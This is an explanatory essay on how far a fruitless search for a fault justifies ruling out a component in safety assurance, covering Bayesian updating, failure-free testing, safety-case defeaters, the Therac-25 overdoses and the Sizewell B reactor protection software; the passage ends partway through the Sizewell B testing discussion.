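# Can failure to find a fault justify excluding a component in the safety assurance of complex systems?

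## What a fruitless search for a fault can show

Safety assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a system will not cause harm. Makers and regulators of aircraft, medical devices, railways and power stations all practise it, and much of their evidence is negative. Engineers run a system through thousands of tests without a failure, reviewers read its code and find no bug, or investigators take apart a suspect component after an accident and find no fault. Someone then has to decide how strong this evidence is and whether it justifies excluding the component, which means treating it as not the cause of a past event or as unable to cause some future hazard.

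Three claims are easily confused after a fruitless search. "We found no fault" describes the search, and can be true even if the search was poor. "This component is an unlikely cause" is a judgement of probability. To make it, investigators need to know how suspect the component was before the search and how good the search was at finding faults of the relevant kind. "This component cannot be the cause" is a much stronger claim, and requires an argument that no fault in the component, known or unknown, could have produced the event. For example, the unit may have had no power at the time, or a mechanical stop may block the dangerous movement whatever the software commands. A fruitless search establishes this claim only if it was certain to catch every fault that matters. When NASA searched Toyota's electronic throttle and found no cause for reports of runaway acceleration, its engineers were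 careful not to claim that none could exist.

Excluding a component after an incident also differs from claiming beforehand that it will not fail. After an incident, we know something went wrong, so evidence against one possible cause makes the others more likely. Before a system enters service, every component may be sound, and the question is how often each will fail. The incident also changes the probability that a component is faulty. A controller that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a dangerous fault when it left the factory may have a 1 in 3 chance once a machine has done exactly what such a fault would make it do. Clean tests from before the accident do not bring this figure back down, because they are the reason the original figure was so low.

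### Faults that leave no trace

A fault is a defect in hardware, software or configuration that can cause a failure under some conditions. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what it must. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, base much of their analysis on this distinction. On their definitions, a system with no relevant fault never suffers a critical failure, while a faulty system fails with some probability each time it is called on. That probability can be tiny, so a faulty system can run for years without failing and look the same to its owners as a sound one.

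Some faults are random, such as a worn bearing, a cracked solder joint or damp in a connector. They affect individual units at unpredictable times and usually leave physical evidence. A systematic fault is a design error, such as a software bug. It is present in every copy of the product from the first day and takes effect whenever its triggering conditions occur. Swapping the suspect unit for a spare proves little, because the spare has the same fault.

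Intermittent software faults are especially hard to find after an accident. The trigger may be two tasks accessing the same piece of memory within a few millionths of a second of each other, or a counter overflowing just as an operator presses a key. The fault corrupts a value in working memory, which is lost when the machine overwrites it or loses power. After a restart, the program is bit for bit the same as before the accident and passes the same tests. A log helps only if the designers chose to record the right quantity often enough. Some hardware faults also leave no trace, since a stray particle can flip a bit in a memory chip without damaging it. Investigators may therefore learn very little from finding no fault in a program, far less than they would from finding a burnt-out resistor.

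### How far an empty search should move anyone

How little a fruitless search shows depends on two numbers. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the fault is there. Let d, the detection probability, be the chance that this particular search would have found the fault if it were there. Assume no false alarms, which is reasonable when investigators confirm anything they think they have found.

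Now picture 1,000 investigations alike, with p = 0.3. In 300 of them the component has the fault. If d = 0.9, the search finds 270 of those and misses 30. In the other 700 there is nothing to find, and the search finds nothing. That makes 730 empty searches, with a fault still present in 30 of them, or about 4%. If instead d = 0.2, the search misses 240 of the 300, and the fault is present in 240 out of 940 empty searches, which is about 26%. In general the fault is present and missed with probability p(1 − d), and the search comes up empty with probability p(1 − d) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − pd. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

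chance that the fault is present after an empty search = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Chance before the search | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The most worrying results are in the left-hand column, where a search with a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that is present hardly changes the probability that the component is faulty, however many months it took and however many people worked on it. In the bottom row, a component that was the prime suspect still has close to an even chance of being faulty after a search that would have caught nine faults in ten.

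Estimating d accurately is the hard part, because it has to refer to the fault that would explain this event, and a search that is excellent at finding bugs in general can still be very unlikely to find that one. Engineers sometimes estimate d by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds, but planted faults tend to be easier to find than a bug that has survived years of testing. Running the same search twice barely changes d, whereas two searches that each have a 50% chance of finding the fault, and that miss it independently, have a combined d of 0.75.

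### Elimination and the suspects nobody listed

Investigators often reason by elimination, concluding that the driver was at fault because the brakes and wiring were not. This reasoning is valid if the list of possible causes is complete and each cause ruled out was ruled out correctly. In practice, neither condition is fully met, which affects the probability that the remaining cause is the right one.

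Suppose that exactly one thing caused an accident, and that investigators give 30% each to two mechanical parts and a software controller, leaving 10% for something they have not thought of. They search all three and find nothing. The searches of the mechanical parts had d = 0.9, and the search of the software had d = 0.2. Multiply each suspect's share by the chance that its search would miss, and rescale so that the shares add up to one. The mechanical parts fall to between 7% and 8% each. The unlisted cause rises from 10% to 25%. The software rises from 30% to 60%. Investigators looked at the software, found no fault, and ought to come away twice as suspicious of it as they were, because they have cleared its rivals much more convincingly than they have cleared the software itself. (The formula in the last section gave 26% for the same p and d because there nobody had searched the rivals.)

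If the software search is as good as the others, with d = 0.9 throughout, the probability of each of the three listed suspects drops to about 16% and that of the unlisted cause rises to 53%. Thorough searches that find nothing should lead investigators to consider causes outside their list. An investigator who had assigned no probability to an unlisted cause would miss this, because each suspect would still have a probability of one third after the searches.

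Assuming a single cause makes it easier to justify excluding a component. Many accidents happen only when two or three things coincide, and a component that meets its own specification can still be part of the explanation.

### What a run of failure-free trials is worth

Before a system enters service, a fruitless search for a fault is usually a run of tests without a failure. The rule of three gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate after such a run. If q is the chance that the system fails on any one trial, the chance of N trials in a row without failure is (1 − q)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − q)^N = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3.00. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/N. After 1,000 clean trials, it is about 3 in 1,000. Higher confidence requires more trials. To support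 a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%.

The bound never reaches zero, and it depends on three assumptions: the trials are representative of real use, they are independent of one another, and the system in service is the one that went through them.

Systematic faults make it hard to assume that trials are independent. A tester who runs a deterministic program a hundred times on each of ten inputs has made only ten independent trials, so the upper bound on the probability of failure is about one in four. Strictly speaking, every software update breaks the assumption that the system is unchanged. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* illustrates the problem of representativeness with a medical device whose maker claims that the keypad markings are unambiguous and offers logs in which no user made an entry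 error. But there may have been too few trials to cover every situation that exposes an ambiguity, or the users or conditions may have been untypical. The doubts about users and conditions are still open at the end of the worked example. Safety standards that accept a record of past service as evidence attach conditions for much the same reasons.

Testing is a search for faults, so the updating rule applies to it, and a clean result is much weaker evidence against rare faults than against frequent ones. If a fault appears on a fraction f of demands, N independent trials will detect it with probability d = 1 − (1 − f)^N. A thousand trials are almost certain to expose a fault that appears once in 100 demands, but they have less than a 10% chance of exposing one that appears once in 10,000. If they find nothing, a 30% probability that the rarer fault exists falls only to 28%.

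For very demanding targets, then, testing alone is hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby put the flight tests before an airliner's certification at perhaps 1,000 flights, and note that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 150 million by 2019. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean flights cannot exclude a failure rate that would produce 450,000 failures over that many. Yet airliners are in fact very safe, and their explanation is that regulators also have grounds, from design and analysis, for believing that no critical fault is present at all. If c is the confidence that the system has no such fault, the chance of surviving n demands is

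c + (1 − c)(1 − f)^n

and the first term does not shrink however large n becomes. With c = 0.9, the chance of a lifetime without critical failure is at least 90%, before anyone counts a single test. The remaining 10% is where experience comes in. They cite a result by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that holds even for the least favourable assumption about f: with c above 0.9, the predicted chance of survival stays well above that floor so long as the system has already come through more than a tenth of the demands in question. Flight tests can cover the first few months of a small fleet, those months can cover the next few, and so on.

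Confidence from design also reduces the amount of testing needed. If that confidence, c, is 0.9, showing that a faulty version would fail less than once in 100 demands is enough for an overall rate below 1 in 1,000. That takes about 300 failure-free trials instead of 3,000. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a full treatment has to justify handling the two beliefs separately. The result also depends on c, which has to come from an argument about how the system works, and someone has to check that argument.

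### Safety cases and defeaters

Such an argument is usually made in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The wider term "assurance case" also covers security and other properties. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee of the 1970s, which had noticed that detailed safety rules encouraged compliance without thought and went out of date almost as soon as they took effect. The remedy was to make operators assess their own risks and justify their controls. Safety cases have since spread to oil and gas, railways, defence, cars and some medical devices.

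People writing a safety case can be tempted to collect favourable evidence. The standard protection is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the case. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) works through an example that involves a fruitless search. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, and the evidence is that static analysis, an automated inspection of the code without running it, found no coding errors.

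A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, in this case that the code does contain an error of the kind static analysis can detect. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. Perhaps the tool misses some errors of that kind, the engineers misused it, a reviewer dismissed a real error as a false alarm, or nobody ran the tool on part of the code. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Even if the static analysis is flawless, the system can still be unreliable because of timing errors, a confusing user interface, or a specification that describes the wrong behavior.

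Undermining defeaters are reasons to think the detection probability, d, is lower than the tool's maker advertises for the faults the tool is meant to find. Undercutting defeaters point to whole classes of fault for which d is roughly zero.

Eliminative argumentation builds the entire case from such doubts. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) adopt Francis Bacon's idea, by way of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, that confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons for doubting it and show those reasons to be false. Favourable evidence counts only insofar as it removes a particular doubt. They score confidence as "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i the number removed, and call this a Baconian probability.

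Their example is a program with four blocks of code and one successful test that passes through three of them. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, defined as one that makes every run through its block fail. There are four rebutting doubts, one per block, and the test removes three. A short proof removes the only undercutting doubt. There are also three undermining doubts, which remain: the tester may have misjudged what counts as success, the result may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. The test and the proof together remove four of the eight doubts. A single clean run can remove the doubt about a block only because the definition of "egregious" sets the detection probability at one. Most bugs that matter in accident investigations cause some runs to fail but not others, and a clean run cannot completely remove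 the doubt about bugs like these.

The three researchers state plainly that the score is not an ordinary probability. If each block has one chance in 1,000 of containing an egregious error, the program is 99.6% likely to be free of them before any test and 99.9% likely after it, while the Baconian score for the four blocks goes from 0 out of 4 to 3 out of 4. Counting the program's two possible paths instead of its four blocks would make the score after the same test 1 out of 2. Once a doubt has been removed, further evidence doesn't change the score. If 15,000 successful tests remove a doubt about the failure rate, running 30,000 adds nothing to the score, although by the rule of three it halves the upper bound on that rate. The method is useful because it makes people write down what a fruitless search was supposed to rule out. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical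 products, used it in preparing for a 2018 certification. The company reports that the method seems to make the assurance case more honest, which is believable even though the company is judging its own work.

### The doubt that nobody wrote down

An obvious objection is that the Baconian score counts only the doubts people have listed. Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that if people have overlooked important defeaters, the score can be high while the real probability that the claim is true is low. Removing three of four doubts is meaningful only if the reader knows that no other doubt matters, or at least knows what the four were and how hard competent people looked for more. An accident inquiry has the same problem when the actual cause is not on its list of suspects.

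Goodenough and colleagues concede that nobody will ever list every defeater, just as no hazard analysis finds every hazard. In the later keypad paper, they reply that this is true of all safety work, whatever the method. They add that engineers decide at some point that they have dealt with enough doubts, and a written list at least lets a reviewer see where they stopped and object. The keypad argument itself includes an explicit undercutting defeater, which says that the designers may not have identified every relevant design error.

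This seems right as a defence of the practice, but it does not justify the score. Removing the defeater "our list is incomplete" requires evidence about the search for doubts: who took part, whether they had any stake in the answer, which methods they used, and how often similar reviews have missed something important. This amounts to requiring a detection probability for the review. The formula for an empty search for a bug also applies to an empty search for further doubts, so if the review's d is low, finding nothing barely changes the chance that a serious doubt is missing from the list.

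Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, sets a stricter standard for when to stop. It requires a case to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have considered and answered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) treat an objection that nobody has yet investigated as a doubt, which makes the claim it touches "unsupported", a third value alongside true and false. They also distinguish what a piece of evidence measures from what it is useful for. "The search turned up nothing" would be a measured claim and "there is no fault" a useful one, and getting from the first to the second takes a separate argument.

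To judge that step, they suggest several measures, including one from the statistician I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. For a search that finds nothing and gives no false alarms, this ratio is 1/(1 − d), which is 10 when d = 0.9 and 1.25 when d = 0.2. A ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, would mean the search gave no information. Under their rules, evidence whose measure is close to zero leaves the claim unsupported. A weak search that finds nothing therefore does not justify claiming "no fault" in the assurance case, but it does not show that there is a fault either.

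Even a case of this kind cannot show that its list of hazards is complete. Most safety cases contain a step that goes through the known hazards one by one, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such a step establishes only that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". They treat the remaining uncertainty as residual doubts and grade each by its risk, which is the likelihood that the doubt is true multiplied by the harm if it is. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold of concern, so it must be removed or its risk reduced. Minor doubts are tolerable individually but can add up, so they have to be counted. Ten might be acceptable where a hundred would not be. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold even when added together. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby leave both the grading and the threshold to expert judgement.

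That caution about numbers looks wise. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument, found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice, and constructed cases in which some gave implausible ones. The same objection applies to p and d in the updating rule, since both are often educated guesses. The rule is still useful with rough inputs, because its answer is often far enough from any sensible threshold that errors in them wouldn't change the decision. Suppose a component could kill someone and nobody can defend a detection probability above 0.2 for the search. Finding nothing then lowers a 30% suspicion of a fault only to about 26%, which the component's owners could not grade as minor under any sensible threshold.

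## The Therac-25 radiation machine, whose maker ruled out its software

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), looked first for faults in the hardware, could not reproduce the accidents, and repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Two software bugs later explained three of the overdoses, but nobody has established which errors caused the other three. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account, draws on lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not get details of how AECL developed its software and had to infer most of that from letters and testimony.

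### Software in place of interlocks

The machine produced a narrow beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, the electrons treated the patient directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe intensity. For deeper tumours, the beam hit a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable. In its third position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

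The earlier Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off if something was out of place, whatever the computer did. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to move the turntable and check its position. One programmer had developed this software over several years, starting from the code of an even older machine.

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of events that could cause it and gives each event a probability. The analysis assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It included computer errors, but apparently only those caused by faulty hardware, stray particles or electrical noise. The report gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion, and "Computer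 selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, but justified neither figure.

Testing could not have justified them either. By the rule of three, a bound of 10⁻¹¹ requires about 300 billion failure-free trials. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use. The analysis correctly stated that software does not wear out, but that does not justify leaving design errors out of a fault tree.

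### The suspected switch at Hamilton

The first known overdose was at the Kennestone clinic in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the clinic's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later its engineers told him that it could not. He later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, whereas a normal single dose is about 200 rads. AECL's answer seems to have rested on how the engineers believed the machine worked, since Leveson and Turner found no sign of a careful investigation.

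Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice because the machine often stopped without harming anyone. It stopped again, and after five attempts it locked. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it, and the clinic treated six more patients that day without incident. An AECL technician later estimated that the first patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

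AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but they suspected a momentary failure in one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position. They wired in the error signals that such a failure would produce and found that a single wrong bit could make the reported position ambiguous. They also found that the plunger that locked the turntable could engage when the table was far out of place. AECL improved the switch logic, added a software check and announced that the hazard rate was now better by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

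The experiment could show that a switch failure was able to confuse the computer, but not that this had happened at Hamilton. It had almost no chance of revealing a software error, because the engineers had supplied the false signal themselves. AECL admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause, and its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were inconclusive. Leveson and Turner point out that investigators can always blame a software error on a temporary hardware failure, because software acts on the world only through sensors and actuators. To tell the two apart, investigators need a record of what the program was doing at the time, and the Therac-25 did not keep an adequate one.

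The factor of 100,000 was also far larger than what AECL knew could justify. To reduce the total hazard that much, a repair has to remove at least 99.999% of it. If there was a 10% chance that the accident had another cause that the repair did not address, the expected hazard fell by a factor of ten at most. Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from combining the typical failure probability of a microswitch, about 1 in 100,000, with the machine's other interlocks. Such a calculation does not account for faults outside the switch.

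A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate sensor, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked for one too. The sensor would have helped whether the false position reading came from a switch or from the program, so AECL could have installed it without knowing the cause. AECL did not install one at the time.

### A repair as proof of innocence at Yakima

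In December 1985 a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff considered chemotherapy, but it would have affected other treated areas too and would not have left stripes. She slept with a heating pad, so they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the pattern. The slotted trays used to block part of the beam could have made such stripes, but the staff had already thrown them away.

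The hospital wrote to AECL, which replied in February 1986 that the damage could not have come from "any malfunction of the Therac-25 or by any operator error". AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

According to *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later retelling of the case, AECL did not investigate this report and ruled out the machine partly because of the claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude. That figure rested on an unconfirmed guess about an earlier accident, but AECL used it as evidence that this one could not have happened. The hospital's physicist wrote afterwards that the same figure had persuaded the staff.

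The claim about other injuries was wrong, since AECL certainly knew about the one at Hamilton. It may also have known about the one at Marietta, where the patient had sued in November 1985, although AECL said it learned of the lawsuit in March 1986. Three unexplained burns within about six months, among the patients of only eleven machines, would have been much harder to attribute to other causes than one. But each time someone ruled out the machine as the cause of an injury, that injury was left out of the machine's record, and the apparently clean record then helped to rule out the machine again.

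### Tests at the wrong speed

On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the entry, pressed return through the remaining fields and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, and it stopped again. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second dose hit him. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken, so she did not know he had been hurt. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

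The next day, two AECL engineers began a day of tests but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm investigated thoroughly and ruled it out. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, checked the calibration and found it satisfactory. The machine went back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating another patient. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the patient died within three weeks.

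This time Hager took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they got the message to appear, and found that it depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it himself. An AECL engineer rang the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. AECL managed it only after Hager explained that the editing had to be fast, and then measured a dose of 25,000 rads.

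The cause was a race condition, an error in which the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. The program's tasks communicated through shared memory, and the accident went as follows:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode. The data-entry task loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
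3. The program was meant to check for edits throughout the eight seconds. But a delay routine, which ran once for each magnet, cleared the flag that enabled this check at the end of its first run. The program ignored any edits after that.
4. The operator moved up, changed the mode to electron and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over. The screen showed the new mode, and another task moved the turntable to match it.
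5. The data-entry task finished, found the flag from step 2 and passed control to the next stage with the X-ray settings still in place. Apparently nothing in the software compared these settings with the turntable's position.

The patient therefore received a concentrated electron beam at X-ray strength. Its intensity overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the display showed too little radiation and the operator continued the treatment.

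The engineers' day of tests had very little chance of finding this fault. Someone who edits slowly can repeat the test a thousand times without seeing it, so by the updating rule the clean result should have left the engineers' suspicion of the software almost unchanged. The calibration check was just as unlikely to find the fault, because it measured the beam in normal operation. The electrical investigation was a good search for a different fault, and by removing a rival explanation it should have made the software more suspect. The hospital instead concluded that the machine was working properly.

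Experience made this operator more likely to trigger the bug because she typed faster. The centre had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before the first accident, but many of those treatments probably involved slower typing or no correction at all. Those treatments were poor evidence of what would happen when a practised operator corrected a mistake quickly.

The older Therac-20 contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, tried to reproduce the error on his machine and failed at first. Two months later he connected it with a long-standing problem. Whenever new students began using the machine, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. The students edited entries in unusual ways, which sometimes triggered the bug. Hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient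 was hurt. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore not evidence that its software was safe.

### The second bug

As an immediate remedy after the Tyler accidents, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and began a long exchange with AECL over permanent changes. Hospitals kept using the machine in the meantime.

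On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total. The operator had turned the table to the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command to move it back for treatment. The beam came on with the mirror still in its path. The operator saw no dose on the display and pressed the key to proceed, as others had before. AECL estimated from measurements that the patient had received 8,000 to 10,000 rads. He already had terminal cancer, but he died in April from complications related to the overdose.

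This bug was unrelated to fast editing and came from a one-byte counter. While the machine was being set up, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to the counter on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. Because a byte cannot hold a number above 255, the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at exactly that moment, the program skipped the check and did not detect that the turntable was still in the wrong place.

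If a button press was equally likely to coincide with any of the 256 passes, engineers who repeated the set-up 100 times would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing the fault. They would have needed about 770 repetitions for a 95% chance. The tests AECL's engineers ran at Yakima again indicated that the machine was working perfectly.

Investigators had better evidence this time. The operator had accidentally left a piece of film under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another piece with the turntable in the mirror position, and the two appeared to match. After a week of checking the hardware, AECL examined the software and found the counter. Inspecting the code was much more likely to reveal this bug than running the machine, because a reader can see that a counter will overflow without having to press a button at the right instant. The film had also shown which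 turntable position the software must have failed to detect.

AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass. Ed Miller of the FDA thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident. If he was right, AECL had worked on the wrong component 18 months earlier. But there is no way to confirm this, and Leveson and Turner treat it as speculation.

### Why one repaired bug did not clear the rest

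Finding the editing bug explained the two Tyler accidents and made other explanations of them less likely. But if anything, it should have made people more suspicious of the rest of the program. The bug had survived years of testing and use, so these were poor ways of finding faults that depend on timing. It also came from a general weakness in the design. Tasks shared memory without proper synchronisation, so one task could change a value while another was using it. Other parts of the program had the same weakness.

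An FDA official wrote in an internal memo in February 1987 that the proposed changes could reasonably be expected to correct the faults behind the Tyler accidents, but that the agency could not be confident about the whole system. By then the agency knew of two more hazards. After the operator gave the command to turn on the beam, the program could treat some editing keys as the return key and start the exposure. If the prescribed dose was very low, the program could silently substitute a different value.

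AECL's quality assurance manager argued that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which hospitals had not yet received, would have prevented the 1987 accident at Yakima. He may have been right, but the repair to the editing bug would not have helped. The plan also included a new circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse. Such a circuit can stop an overdose even if nobody has found the bug that causes it.

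An FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test results for the editing repair seemed to show that it did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly and that the manager had since seen the machine operate properly.

AECL also hired an outside consultant to inspect the most safety-critical parts of the code. The inspection found no path through the program that would make the functions for spreading the electron beam and selecting its energy misbehave. But according to the final safety report, this could not provide high confidence in their reliability, because the code was complex, used many variables and had been inspected in limited time. AECL therefore added interlocks independent of the computer for both functions, and this time did not treat the failure to find a fault as a reason to exclude them. The report described the code for shutting off the beam and calibrating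 the dose as straightforward and required no extra interlocks for those functions. Leveson and Turner doubted that any part of such a program was straightforward.

Miller wrote in 1987 that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem that might produce a wrong dose, but he was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. His confidence depended on protection that a software bug could not disable. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

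## Partly verified software in nuclear and industrial safety standards

AECL took hardware protection out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software. The designers of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, used software to shut the reactor down in an emergency but also installed a separate protection system that did not use a computer. The regulator still had to decide how far to trust a program that engineers had analysed and tested at length but could not check completely. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reviewed that decision for an official study group on nuclear safety. The group's members included an employee of the reactor's operator, Nuclear Electric, and the regulator sent an observer.

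### A modest claim for the software

The primary protection system reads the reactor's instruments and, if something is wrong, trips the reactor (shuts it down quickly). It has four channels, and any two can trigger an action. This voting protects against a broken sensor or circuit board, but because all four channels run identical copies of the software, a bug could put the same error into every channel at once.

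The plant's safety case required a probability of failure on demand (the chance that a system fails when it has to act) of 1 in 1,000 for this computer-based system and 1 in 10,000 for the hard-wired secondary system. The figure for the computer-based system covered only failures to trip the reactor and keep it safe afterwards. Needless shutdowns, which are less dangerous, had a separate requirement.

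A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Some invented figures show why that division makes sense. Suppose one kind of fault occurs once a year and another once in 10,000 years. A primary system that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands would leave the plant unprotected against the rare fault once in 10 million years, but against the common fault once in 1,000 years, so only the common fault needs a secondary system. If the secondary system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, independently of the primary, the plant would be unprotected against the common fault only once in 10 million years as well.

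The claim that two systems will fail independently is more credible for a computer and a set of simple circuits than for two computers. Littlewood and colleagues reject arguments that multiply the failure probabilities of two different programs, because separate teams can make the same mistakes. They suggest, from limited experimental evidence, that a second version of the software improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. A hard-wired backup can be simple enough for engineers to rule out some classes of design fault by understanding the circuit, which they can rarely do with a program.

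The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, had also limited the reliability that could be claimed for software. In 1991 it judged that software could be credited with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 if its makers met every part of a demanding special procedure. The claim at Sizewell B was ten times more modest than this limit. The inspectorate considered 1 in 100,000 impossible to demonstrate with the techniques then available. It also wanted to know how sensitive the plant's overall risk was to the software's reliability. Analysts could worsen the assumed failure probability until the risk became intolerable, and the evidence then had to support a figure better than that by a clear margin. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case.

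### How much of the program analysis could reach

Westinghouse supplied the protection system, and Nuclear Electric then ran its own assessment, with an effort comparable to the developer's. Programmers had written most of the code in PL/M-86, an Intel language, under rules that excluded practices known to cause errors. The assessment included a static analysis with a tool called MALPAS, which builds a mathematical model of the code so that analysts can compare what the code does with its specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) calls this work retrospective because the analysts applied the method after the program was written. Nuclear Electric's engineers also worked to show that the contents of the memory chips matched the source code, since an analysis of the source is irrelevant if the machine runs different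 code.

This kind of analysis examines all the values a variable might take, so it can find errors that thousands of test runs would miss. It is well suited to finding errors like the Therac-25 counter that overflowed on every 256th pass. But the tools of the 1990s could handle only a limited part of most programming languages, so analysts often had to translate the code first, which was slow and could introduce errors. The tools were also designed for programs that do one thing at a time, which made them poorly suited to finding errors between concurrent tasks, such as the race condition that killed two patients in Texas. Analysts could extend them to very simple cases of concurrency, but only with a great deal of manual work.

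Comparing code with its specification also cannot reveal errors in the specification itself, which Littlewood and colleagues say generally have the most serious effects. They report evidence, some of it from Sizewell B, that expert reviewers can be very effective at finding faults in code, and that different methods of review seem to catch different kinds of fault. The probability of detection might therefore be very high for arithmetic errors, low for timing errors and zero for a missing requirement, and a single figure for "the static analysis" would hide these differences.

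### The argument over random testing

The assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the software was good enough to support the claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. Their evidence was the quality of the development process, analysis of the finished product and dynamic testing, which means running the program and checking its responses. Others thought that Nuclear Electric should have strengthened the evidence for the same claim with a long run of simulated emergencies, chosen at random in the proportions in which real ones would occur. This would have allowed a direct calculation of the failure probability.

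The number of tests needed comes from the same calculation as the rule of three. Supporting a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand at 99% confidence takes 4,600 tests without a failure. The test equipment for the Sizewell B system needed about five minutes per test, so those tests would take 16 days of continuous running. At the same confidence, 1 in 10,000 would take 46,000 tests and just over five months, and 1 in 100,000 would take 460,000 tests and more than four years.

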